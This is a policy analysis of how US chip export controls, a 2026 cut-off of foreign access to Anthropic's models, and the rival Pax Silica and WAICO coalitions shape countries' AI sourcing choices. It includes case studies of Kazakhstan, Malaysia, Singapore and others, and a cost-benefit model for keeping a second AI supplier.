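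### How allies reacted

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, responded within two days, saying that nobody had done anything wrong but that it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify" (Bloomberg, *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*, 2026). The European Union was preparing to join Pax Silica when the order arrived. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, said security measures should not discriminate against trusted partners and challenged Washington "to find a more trusted partner than Europe" (Bertuzzi, *AI takes centre stage at G7*, 2026).

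French president Emmanuel Macron led the G7 talks on access for trusted partners, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Britain lobbied for an exemption, but a source told the *Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of one (City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*). When Commerce made exceptions, American organisations came first, which suggests being an ally counted for little.

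Some of these politicians already wanted their countries to build alternatives to American technology, so the order gave them a convenient example. The stock market reaction is also ambiguous. Days after the order, Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) released GLM-5.2, and its shares rose as much as 48 percent, according to the Washington Examiner's *America’s AI edge is trust. China is betting we’ll squander it* (2026). Investors may have expected customers to leave American suppliers, or simply liked a strong new model.

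### Why a local data center does not remove dependence

Governments often respond to the risk of a cut-off by building data centers at home. They call the goal sovereign AI, meaning national control over the computing power, data and models a country relies on. A domestic data center is subject to domestic law, but American law can also apply to the company that runs it, the chips inside and the models on those chips. In June it made no difference where a Fable customer's own servers were.

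Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, examined who runs data centers outside the United States. They gathered public reports on 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion in total, and recorded each operator's nationality. Few projects disclose their computing power, so the researchers used the money invested as a rough substitute:

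| Operator | Share of all investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| American | 48% | 56% |
| Domestic | 11% | 19% |
| Chinese | 5% | About 0% |
| Other foreign | About 0% | About 0% |
| Not identified | 36% | 25% |

American companies ran only 18 percent of the projects, so theirs were much larger than average. The researchers combined their result with an estimate that 54 percent of the world's data-center capacity is in the United States. American law could then reach

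0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 76 percent

of the world's capacity through either the location or the operator. This counts none of the unidentified operators as American. If Americans ran the same share of those projects as of the identified ones, about 75 percent, the total would be nearly 89 percent. However, the researchers probably missed many Chinese data centers, which would lower both figures. Their data also end in the third quarter of 2024 and include projects that companies may never build.

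Washington's legal claim may not let it shut down a customer in, say, Chile. That would depend on the operator's cooperation, Chilean law and any agreement between the two governments. The claim still matters for privacy, because both the United States and China have laws that can compel their companies to hand over data stored abroad. Using Fable adds a smaller privacy risk, because Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days to help it detect attacks.

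A country can hire a domestic operator and still depend on American hardware. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed GPUs in every AI project whose chips they could identify. American companies had some role, such as owner, operator, funder or supplier, in projects worth 93 percent of the AI investment, compared with 0.3 percent for Chinese companies. Even if the data undercount Chinese projects badly, a country that dealt only with China in 2024 would have given up most of the foreign money and equipment available for AI data centers.

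BIS's November rule may deepen the dependence in Southeast Asia and Brazil, because it exempts American operators from the licences that local ones need. If the Americans win more of the business, Malaysia will have more AI computing power within its borders, but companies under US jurisdiction will control more of it.

### What sovereign AI can and cannot buy

Training a leading model at home would end a country's dependence on foreign models, but almost no country can afford to keep doing it. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of the final training run has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and will pass $1 billion by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs costs $3–5 billion and needs 130–180 megawatts of power. Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the center of Britain's public AI capacity, draws about 5 megawatts.

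By one estimate, improved methods halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability about every eight months, which is roughly a 23-fold reduction over three years. A determined country can therefore build a model that matches the leading models of a few years ago. That may be enough to sort documents or check routine code, but it is a weak defence against attackers with newer models.

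Even rich countries' AI programmes rely on foreign partners or hardware. Woodward and Rogoyski report that CNAS found about 70 percent of national AI projects involve a foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those partners are American. The European Union plans clusters of about 100,000 chips each, but it will import the chips and pay roughly twice American electricity prices to run them.

More modest goals are within reach of many governments, at costs Woodward and Rogoyski give as rough orders of magnitude:

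- Running existing models on domestically controlled machines, for government and critical infrastructure, costs tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars.
- Adapting an open-weight model to a national language or a particular field costs less than $10 million per model.
- Training and employing people who can test and run models costs tens of millions of dollars a year.

These purchases can keep essential services working during a cut-off, but they do not provide the newest models. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments also need negotiated guarantees, with published criteria for restrictions and advance consultation.

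Such guarantees may not satisfy every country. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but could still deny the service in a crisis, and its European allies built their own satellite system, Galileo. Russia and China also built their own, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. This kind of independence makes less sense for AI, because navigation satellites stay useful for many years, while a model falls behind within months.

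### What open-weight models insure against

An open-weight model that a ministry stores and runs itself is the cheapest protection against an order like the one in June, because nobody abroad can switch it off. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, goes further, writing that no country can suddenly ban the use of open-source AI.

CEPA's claim is too strong, because a government can forbid companies under its jurisdiction to use or host a model even if copies survive elsewhere. In July 2026, after reports that Washington was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, an association writing on behalf of 179 founders and companies urged the government to preserve American developers' access to them. If such limits applied to American cloud companies' services abroad, customers in other countries could lose access to Chinese models hosted there. Woodward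 and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights themselves and keep enough computing power to run them, since Washington or Beijing could cut off access to a hosted open model as easily as to a closed one.

Export controls can also restrict access to that computing power. Moonshot recommends linking 64 or more AI chips to run Kimi K3. Sixty-four Nvidia GB300s total about 3.8 million TPP, equivalent to roughly 240 H100s, and a Malaysian university would need an American licence to buy them. An open-weight model can replace a closed one, but a country that has lost its supply of chips can run only smaller models on whatever hardware it has left.

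Open weights also give a country little protection against missing out on the newest abilities. K3, for example, was well behind the best closed models at hacking. Criminals and hostile states can also use open models and remove their safeguards. A country cut off from closed models could then face attackers with nearly the best tools while its own defenders lacked them. Beijing could make this worse by withholding later models.

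### When a second supplier pays for itself

A government can treat a second supplier as insurance and compare the premium with the expected benefit. In any year, keeping one is worthwhile if

p × r × L > h + q × E

The left side is the expected loss that the second supplier prevents, where p is the chance that the main supplier's government cuts the country off, L is the resulting loss, and r is the share of that loss the second supplier avoids. The right side is the expected cost of having the second supplier, where h is the yearly expense, q is the added risk that the main supplier's government excludes the country for having it, and E is the cost of that exclusion.

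The numbers here are illustrative, in millions of dollars. Suppose the chance of a cut-off is 10 percent, the loss would be 100, and the second supplier would prevent 60 percent of it. The expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.6 × 100 = 6. If the supplier costs 3 a year and exclusion would cost 50, then

6 > 3 + 50q

holds only while q is below 6 percent. Even a small risk of punishment can make the second supplier a bad buy.

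An ultimatum works by raising q, but its effect depends on what the country would lose:

| Illustrative case | p | q | L | E | Benefit | Cost | Does hedging pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ultimatum, small risk of exclusion | 10% | 3% | 100 | 50 | 6 | 4.5 | Yes |
| Ultimatum threatens the chip supply | 10% | 50% | 100 | 50 | 6 | 28 | No |
| The same, and the country now fears a cut-off more | 20% | 50% | 100 | 50 | 12 | 28 | No |
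| Ultimatum threatens only a coalition seat worth little | 10% | 50% | 100 | 2 | 6 | 4 | Yes |
| Cut-offs last 18 days, not a year | 10% | 3% | 5 | 50 | 0.3 | 4.5 | No |

The State Department's draft letter of August 2026 fits the fourth case, because it threatened members with losing their place in the American-led coalition rather than their chips. With E at 2, hedging would be worthwhile even if exclusion were certain. A credible threat to chip supplies would be far stronger. If exclusion were certain and E were 50, a country with these numbers would keep the second supplier only if it thought a cut-off was at least about 88 percent likely.

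The last case assumes that losses build up evenly over a year, so an 18-day interruption would cost about a twentieth as much as a full year's. If so, another interruption as short as June's would not justify an expensive hedge. The hedge would make sense only if a government feared a longer interruption, or expected most of the damage to come in the first days, when nobody has a replacement ready.

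Nobody can measure p, because Washington has cut off foreign users of a leading American model only once, which is too little evidence to predict how often it will happen or how long it will last. The other values depend on which second supplier a country picks. Storing an open-weight model is cheap and, so far, carries little risk of punishment. Installing Huawei's chips costs more and could endanger a country's access to Nvidia's.

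The inequality also treats the second supplier as independent of the first. If the second supplier is a Chinese model running on American chips, r is high when Washington blocks American models, but if Washington blocks new chips, r falls as the existing ones age. Beijing might also cut the country off, which would lower r further. A government may reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster, just as people buy fire insurance that costs more than it pays out on average. A second supplier can also be worth having even if nobody ever cuts the country off, because it helps the country negotiate better prices and terms.

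The risk of exclusion also depends on what other governments do. Washington can exclude one country that keeps Chinese suppliers as a warning to others, but it would struggle to exclude dozens at once without shrinking the market it wants for American AI. Keeping Chinese suppliers therefore becomes somewhat safer as more countries do it.

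## How countries have responded

The United States can quickly harm a country that needs thousands of Nvidia chips, but it has little leverage over one that only wants a cheap AI model for its civil service. Governments' behaviour since 2025 fits this difference fairly well. Most have followed American rules on chips, some under visible pressure, while many have taken the models and diplomatic memberships they wanted from both the United States and China.

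### Kazakhstan's double membership

Kazakhstan has risked Washington's displeasure most directly, as the only country in both Pax Silica and WAICO. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, wants the country to process minerals, build data centers and export technology rather than only supply raw materials, according to *Казахстан присоединяется к инициативе Pax Silica для развития AI-инфраструктуры* in the Kazakh newspaper Kazpravda. Madiyev signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington on 25 June 2026. Three weeks later Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai, where President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev stood at Xi Jinping's right for the group photograph and opened his speech in Mandarin, RUSI reports.

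Kazakhstan has signed large deals with both American and Chinese partners. In June, its government signed agreements with Firebird, an American startup backed by Nvidia, for data centers in the city of Ekibastuz. The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Secures $10 Billion AI Investment With NVIDIA, Firebird* (2026) describes a planned cluster of 100,000 GPUs, which officials expect to earn at least $3 billion a year from foreign customers. The $10 billion is a maximum, according to Stan's *Kazakhstan signs $10bn AI deal with Nvidia-backed Firebird* (2026). During Tokayev's July visit to Shanghai, Kazakhstan and China signed more than 70 commercial agreements worth over $15 billion, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Digital Infrastructure* news page. Those agreements cover transport, finance and farming as well as AI, so the two totals can't be used to tell which country is investing more in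 Kazakh AI.

The State Department's August draft letter would have required Kazakhstan to give up one of the two memberships. Four days after Reuters reported on the letter, the Kazakh and Chinese academies of sciences agreed to jointly build an AI platform for research. The two countries were also developing AI models for water management, Eurasianet reports. In October the department took a similar position publicly, telling the Associated Press that countries could not be trusted partners in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision, according to The Korea Times' *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn*. The word "substantively" leaves the department room to tolerate a member that signs the Chinese agreement but does little with it.

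Secretary of State Marco Rubio took a much softer line when he met the foreign ministers of five Central Asian states in Samarkand on 19 October. "Countries want to have as many relationships as possible," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Rubio seeks to expand Central Asia ties with pomp-filled Uzbekistan visit*. He denied that Washington was telling the region to stop working with anyone else (Zerkalo.az's *В Самарканде проходит Министерская встреча «С5+1»*).

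Four days later Jensen Huang visited Kazakhstan, and Nvidia disclosed that Firebird held an American export licence for 45,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs, according to Kazpravda. Those GPUs equal roughly 100,000 to 170,000 H100s, depending on which Blackwell chips Firebird buys. Under the abandoned 2025 tiers, all of Kazakhstan's unvetted buyers together could have received about 50,000 H100s over three years. BIS may have granted the licence before Kazakhstan joined WAICO, so the licence does not prove that officials ignored the membership. But officials had not withdrawn the licence three months after the signing in Shanghai.

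Kazakhstan has few of the chips so far. Its telecoms company, Kazakhtelecom, has installed 400 H200s and 480 B300s. The first Ekibastuz data center should open in the second quarter of 2027, and Firebird plans to start commercial service in the third quarter. BIS has licensed 45,000 of the 100,000 chips in the plan, so Washington can still refuse the rest.

The Remote Access Rule also limits who can rent the computing power. Its threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 200 GB300s, less than half a percent of the licensed chips. Kazakhstan borders both China and Russia, but without a further licence Firebird could rent no more than that to Chinese and Russian companies at one site. Kazakhstan can belong to both groups, but its largest AI project will have to find most of its customers outside China and Russia.

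Washington has reasons to be lenient with Kazakhstan. The Times of Central Asia reports that Kazakhstan mined about 40 percent of the world's uranium in 2025 and was the source of 28 percent of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactor operators, second only to Canada. Kazakhstan also agreed in November 2025 to join the Abraham Accords, the American-led agreements under which Muslim-majority states normalise or deepen ties with Israel. Jacob Helberg, who runs Pax Silica, said in January 2026 that minerals and chip manufacturing raise "different levels of sensitivity". On that reasoning, a uranium supplier can keep closer ties with China than a chipmaker can.

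Kazakhstan's hedging on AI also follows from its existing foreign policy. Kukeyeva's *From Balancing to Active Hedging* traces how the war in Ukraine pushed the country from balancing its neighbours towards active hedging among Russia, China, Europe, the United States, the Turkic states and the Gulf. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat at Harvard's Davis Center, says the country benefits from American and Chinese investment but is in a "very precarious spot".

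### Malaysia follows the American rules

Malaysia had more to lose. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-center investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. Data centers and cloud computing made up 35 percent of the investment its authorities approved in the first nine months of 2026, The Straits Times reports. Much of this business depended on American chips and Chinese tenants, so each tightening of American policy affected Malaysia directly.

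On 19 May 2025, six days after BIS warned buyers worldwide about Huawei's Ascend chips, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would be the first to run Ascend servers "at national scale". Malaysia planned to deploy 3,000 units by 2026, along with a model from DeepSeek, according to Bloomberg's report in the Taipei Times (2025). David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said the Trump administration had eased the Biden-era chip rules "just in time", Malay Mail (2025) reports. Within a day, Teo's office withdrew her remarks without explanation.

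*Malaysian govt not involved in Skyvast-Huawei AI initiatives, Miti clarifies* (The Star, 2025) reports that Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the trade ministry said the government was not involved in the project. Teo may have given official backing to a private plan that was far from delivery, in which case Malaysia gave up an endorsement rather than hardware. Still, the timing is consistent with American pressure, and the speed of the retraction suggests that officials thought a public link to Ascend chips could hurt them.

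Two months later, Malaysia began requiring permits for anyone exporting, transhipping or moving high-performance American AI chips through the country. Reuters described this as a response to pressure from Washington. Malaysia nonetheless became a founding member of WAICO in July 2026 and has not joined Pax Silica.

The pressure grew in November 2026, when the allegations against Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, drew attention to its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. The government's position moved quickly:

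- On 12 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said there were no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. Johari could not see what law applied if the company had bought GPUs for use in its own data centers, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).
- On 13 November the ministry said it was working with customs officers to find out whether Speedmatrix had re-exported chips.
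- On 18 November, two days after BIS released the Remote Access Rule, Johari told data-center operators that "you must comply with US rules and regulations" or not operate in Malaysia.
- On 24 November the ministry had the investment agency advise every operator not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies that BIS had just blacklisted, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*.

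Johari gave the warning to operators in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of an economic summit that China was hosting. The 24 November advice goes further than the American blacklist, which restricts sending goods to the companies but does not forbid renting them data center space. One of the seven companies is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, so a founding member of China's AI organisation is now telling its data centers to turn away part of one of China's largest technology companies.

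Malaysia is also writing some of the American requirements into its own law. Data centers will have to report their electricity use and the GPUs they import, but only GPUs that American export controls cover, Johari said in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. The government expects to introduce a data-center bill in parliament in 2027. For now it is enforcing rules without knowing how many businesses they affect, because operators never had to name their customers, and a company that only rents out space may not know who uses the machines. Sources told The Straits Times that ByteDance leases about 90 percent of computing capacity in Johor. But a source familiar with DayOne, a large operator, said TikTok accounts for less than 40 percent of DayOne's customer bookings and uses ordinary processors there, which the rule does not cover.

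Malaysia's compliance with the US controls has softened their effect on its construction companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* reports that American firms need no licence to install chips there, and that the Malaysian bank Kenanga expects demand to remain strong but shift towards American customers. Builders won a record RM18.2 billion ($4.4 billion) in data-centre contracts in 2026, and Kenanga says the builders among its clients work mainly for Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Only 55 of the 117 approved projects are operating, so much of the shift could happen in data centres that have not been built yet.

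Operators with Chinese tenants, and their financiers, bear more of the cost. DayOne and Firmus Grid, an Australian company, have put stock-market listings on hold, and AirTrunk has postponed a $1.5 billion fund-raising. A former manager of a Malaysian project thinks that up to half of the contracted future capacity in Southeast Asia may never be built. A Johor state official expects delays but not widespread cancellations. Neither forecast is based on published contracts.

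### Indonesia and Singapore

Indonesia wants several suppliers. In The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia walks AI tightrope between China, US* (2026), Airlangga Hartarto, the coordinating economy minister who signed the WAICO agreement, denied that the Chinese and American initiatives conflict and described a "multisource" strategy that includes a British chip company. The newspaper also reported that Indonesia had joined Pax Silica, but this appears to be a mistake. RUSI counts only Kazakhstan as a member of both WAICO and Pax Silica, and The Jakarta Post's *ASEAN must navigate US-China AI rivalry* (2026) lists Singapore and the Philippines as the only Southeast Asian members of Pax Silica. Indonesia's formal commitment to Washington is a trade agreement.

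Indonesia wanted China to give it early influence over a new organisation, WAICO, and help with AI in farming, energy and health care. Airlangga told Xi that founding members could shape WAICO's policies and structure (WAM's *Indonesia ready to support open, inclusive AI ecosystem* (2026)). Beijing wanted active backing in return. In August the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, went to Jakarta and urged Indonesia to help make WAICO a success (Sajid's *China urges Indonesia to back global AI initiative amid US rivalry* (2026)). The same week a Chinese spokesman said Beijing "firmly opposes forcing countries to take sides". Because Beijing did not ask Indonesia to leave anything, its request was easier to accept than the American draft letter.

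Analysts warned that joining WAICO could limit Indonesia's access to American models and technology (Yuniar (2026), in *Indonesia's AI ambitions test US-China balancing act*). In November, Indonesia was one of the five countries that BIS named. The four Southeast Asian countries on the list all have an industry that rents computing power to foreign customers, many of them Chinese. WAICO membership is a poor explanation for the list, because only Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil had joined the Chinese organisation. Singapore was a founder of Pax Silica, and Thailand had joined neither as of September.

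Singapore's case is some evidence against the view that aligning with the United States earns American trust. Singapore helped found Pax Silica and inspected Megaspeed with American officials, but it still appeared on the November list, and BIS blacklisted three companies there a week later.

Singapore has kept its options open. In September its digital minister, Josephine Teo, told parliament that the government was considering an invitation to join WAICO and would judge each initiative by its objectives and how well it suited Singapore's interests (The Straits Times' *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc*). Anthropic is opening an office in the city, and Semafor lists Singapore among governments that seem relaxed about building local models on Chinese ones. If Singapore joined WAICO, it would test the State Department's October statement far more severely than Kazakhstan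 has, because Singapore is a founder of the American coalition and handles much more sensitive technology.

### Chinese models on Gulf states' American chips

The Gulf states have money to spend on large data centers and want American chips for them. The United Arab Emirates gave up the most, including G42's Huawei equipment and Chinese investments, and in return got chips and a planned five-gigawatt campus. It also belongs to Pax Silica.

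Saudi Arabia shows that the United States demands much less of other countries on Chinese AI models than on Chinese hardware. The Korea Times reports that Humain, a Saudi AI company, launched a platform built on a Chinese company's open model in September 2026, and that the kingdom has a deal with Nvidia to expand its computing power. The state oil company Aramco also uses Chinese AI in its own models, according to Semafor. Washington could object later, but so far nothing comparable to G42's removal of Huawei hardware has happened with Chinese software.

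The difference follows from what American officials can police. A data center full of Huawei equipment needs engineers, spare parts and updates from China, and might give a Chinese supplier access to the building's network. A downloaded model brings no Chinese staff. Officials may still worry about hidden flaws in the model or the habits of developers who build on it, but export licences for chips are a clumsy way to control either.

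### The European Union and Japan

Europe objected loudly to the June order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models, but still moved closer to Washington. Thirteen days after the order, at the Pax Silica summit in Washington, an American official counted the European Union, Germany and the Netherlands among the signatories, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan joins U.S.-led Pax Silica initiative*. The EU had been preparing to join before the order, so the timing is weak evidence of how much the order mattered. Their signing does suggest that the sudden loss of access did not drive European governments away from the coalition.

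European countries had few alternatives to American chips, and the EU's planned AI clusters will run on imported ones. Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argue that aligning with the United States may be vital for Britain and Germany, which need data-center and chip deals with American companies and have no leading models of their own. The two countries' access to advanced AI, they write, "depends on the whims of policymakers in Washington and Beijing". France is trying to reduce its dependence on foreign models through Mistral, its largest AI developer, whose newest model outperforms some advanced Chinese ones. Mistral gives Europe a fallback if the United States or China cuts off access to its models, although Mistral still relies on American chips.

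Japan aligns with Washington on security, chips and technical standards. But it will not reject cheaper Chinese models for what Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor at Kyoto University of Foreign Studies, calls "lower-risk applications". Japan is not among the five countries BIS named, but its data centers still need licences to rent to Chinese customers on the scale of Tencent's contract in Japan.

### Tanzania and Cameroon

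The United States has put much less pressure on poorer countries, partly because they buy few advanced chips. Even in Tanzania, which has a Chinese-built fiber network, officials do not favour Chinese AI. Nkundwe Mwasaga, head of the country's ICT commission, told Semafor that "America leads the pack" while China was "just catching up". The commission is developing a sovereign AI model that local startups can build on with either American or Chinese technology.

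Cameroon has gone further in separating finance from technology. It is among the top recipients of Chinese official grants and loans for projects that use or enable AI, according to AidData, a research lab at the College of William & Mary. Yet its government IT agency is testing a small model for civil servants that was trained on government data and runs on an IBM mainframe. AidData has found such Chinese funding in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, but its definition is broad, and a loan for a project that includes some AI does not necessarily tie the borrower to a Chinese model.

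Both governments' plans are small enough to avoid the main American controls. A small model for civil servants needs little computing power, so an ultimatum over Nvidia's best chips would threaten almost nothing Cameroon uses today. But such small plans also give the two governments little to bargain with. If either later wants a large data center, it will face the same questions about Chinese equipment and customers that Malaysia faces now.

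### Where countries choose and where they mix

The cases differ more by layer than by region:

| Layer | What countries have done | Pressure to choose |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | The Emirates removed Huawei equipment. Malaysia withdrew its Ascend announcement. Kazakhstan and Saudi Arabia are buying Nvidia chips | Strong, through licences and the warning about Ascends |
| Renting out computing power | Malaysia told operators to obey American rules. Lenders have paused loans for data centers with Chinese customers | Strong since November 2026 |
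| Models | Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Japan use or accept Chinese models. Tanzania plans to allow either | Weak so far |
| Investment and infrastructure | Kazakhstan, Malaysia and Cameroon take money or equipment from both sides | Weak, unless the project involves advanced chips |
| Memberships | Kazakhstan joined both groups. Singapore is considering it | Threatened, without a known expulsion |

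American pressure is strongest over scarce goods that Washington controls and can deny to individual buyers, such as advanced chips, and weakest over technology that countries can download. A government that follows American chip rules while using Chinese models may therefore be complying with the only demand that can be enforced, and is not necessarily undecided between the two countries.

A country that buys from Nvidia often had little chance of buying from Huawei instead, because Huawei has few chips to spare. Only Malaysia's case involves an announced Huawei project, and Huawei denied having sold any chips for it. If Huawei could deliver large numbers of its Ascend chips abroad, chip purchases would be a much better test of whether American pressure changes countries' decisions.

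### What buys room to hedge

The Belfer Center's *Kazakhstan* attributes the country's growing influence to its position between larger powers and its reserves of energy and minerals. The other cases help distinguish what attracts the United States and China to a country from what makes them tolerate its divided loyalty.

Abundant energy attracts data center investment, but the chips still come with American conditions. Nvidia's vice-president Rev Lebaredian called Kazakhstan "an excellent place to start" because it has plenty of energy, and customers have already reserved all 215 megawatts of the first phase at Ekibastuz. Malaysia has secured electricity for 12.3 gigawatts of data centers, dozens of times as much, and still had to enforce the American rules.

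Minerals seem to give more protection, because Washington would lose something by excluding a supplier. But Indonesia has large deposits of nickel and copper, which are needed for AI hardware and other technologies, and BIS still named it in November. The licence requirement, though, puts Indonesian buyers in roughly the same position as Kazakh buyers since 2023. Kazakhstan's 45,000 chips show that a country can get large quantities under such a requirement if Washington approves of the project and the company running it.

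Capital helps a country pay for chips and makes it worth negotiating with, but the Emirates still had to choose between American and Chinese hardware. Security ties helped the Emirates more clearly, since BIS cited their military partnership when it raised their status. Such ties tend to earn a country access in exchange for closeness to Washington, while minerals can make Washington more patient with a country that also stays close to Beijing. Singapore cooperated closely with Washington but had little else that Washington lacked, and its reputation as a transit point for chips counted against it.

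Acting together might give smaller countries more freedom, because Washington would have a lot to lose by excluding a whole region. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, wants Southeast Asian governments to coordinate their response and jointly argue for the region's data centers. Teo told Singapore's parliament in September that ASEAN, the regional association, had no position on either initiative. Its members have joined different groups, host different amounts of Chinese business and may each hope to win projects that a neighbor loses.

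### Whether the window is closing

In October, experts told the Associated Press that countries might soon have to pick a side. The evidence for this has grown since. BIS put new limits on rented computing power, and Malaysia began telling its companies to enforce them. Lenders have withdrawn from deals with Chinese customers, and the State Department has said publicly what it had previously only drafted. Beijing has considered limiting the release of leading models, which would add pressure from the Chinese side.

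Other observers think the choice is overstated. *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses*, an opinion article in The Business Times, attributes Southeast Asian decisions on WAICO to each country's development needs, regulations and existing partnerships. Aalok Mehta of CSIS says many countries do not want to pick a side because each side's technology has advantages. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks competition for "swing countries" gives them power, since Beijing needs partners for a new coalition and Washington already has a network of allies. Kazakhstan's licence and Rubio's remarks in Samarkand support this view, though both came before the November rule.

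The two views are compatible if the window is closing for chips and rented computing power but staying open for models and memberships. This fits Malaysia and Indonesia, which have not had to leave WAICO but now depend on case-by-case BIS decisions about chips for their local companies. The main uncertainty is whether Washington will use its control of chips to force choices about models and memberships, for example by refusing a licence to a company that runs a Chinese model or to a country that stays in WAICO. Such a refusal would show that the freedom to use both American and Chinese models had depended on American restraint, but none is known.

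American policy could also loosen. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after BIS released the rule. Chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks or in China's account of the meeting, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. That week Trump suggested in a television interview that the United States could allow Nvidia to sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. If that became policy, Chinese companies could buy the chips a year or two after Kazakhstan's licensed Blackwells should begin commercial service in late 2027. A Malaysian operator that had turned away Chinese tenants would then have lost them because of a restriction that Washington later relaxed.

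China can retaliate by restricting mineral exports. Its tariff truce with the United States runs until 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). China's suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November, and its Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures against the new chip rules, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. A renewed ban would make other mineral producers more valuable to Washington. A gallium plant planned in Kazakhstan would produce 15 tonnes a year and has a long-term supply agreement with the Japanese company Mitsubishi. Kazakhstan also has American backing for a tungsten project. Countries that host data centers, such as Malaysia, have no comparable product to offer, and further retaliation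 would mostly give them another set of rules to follow.
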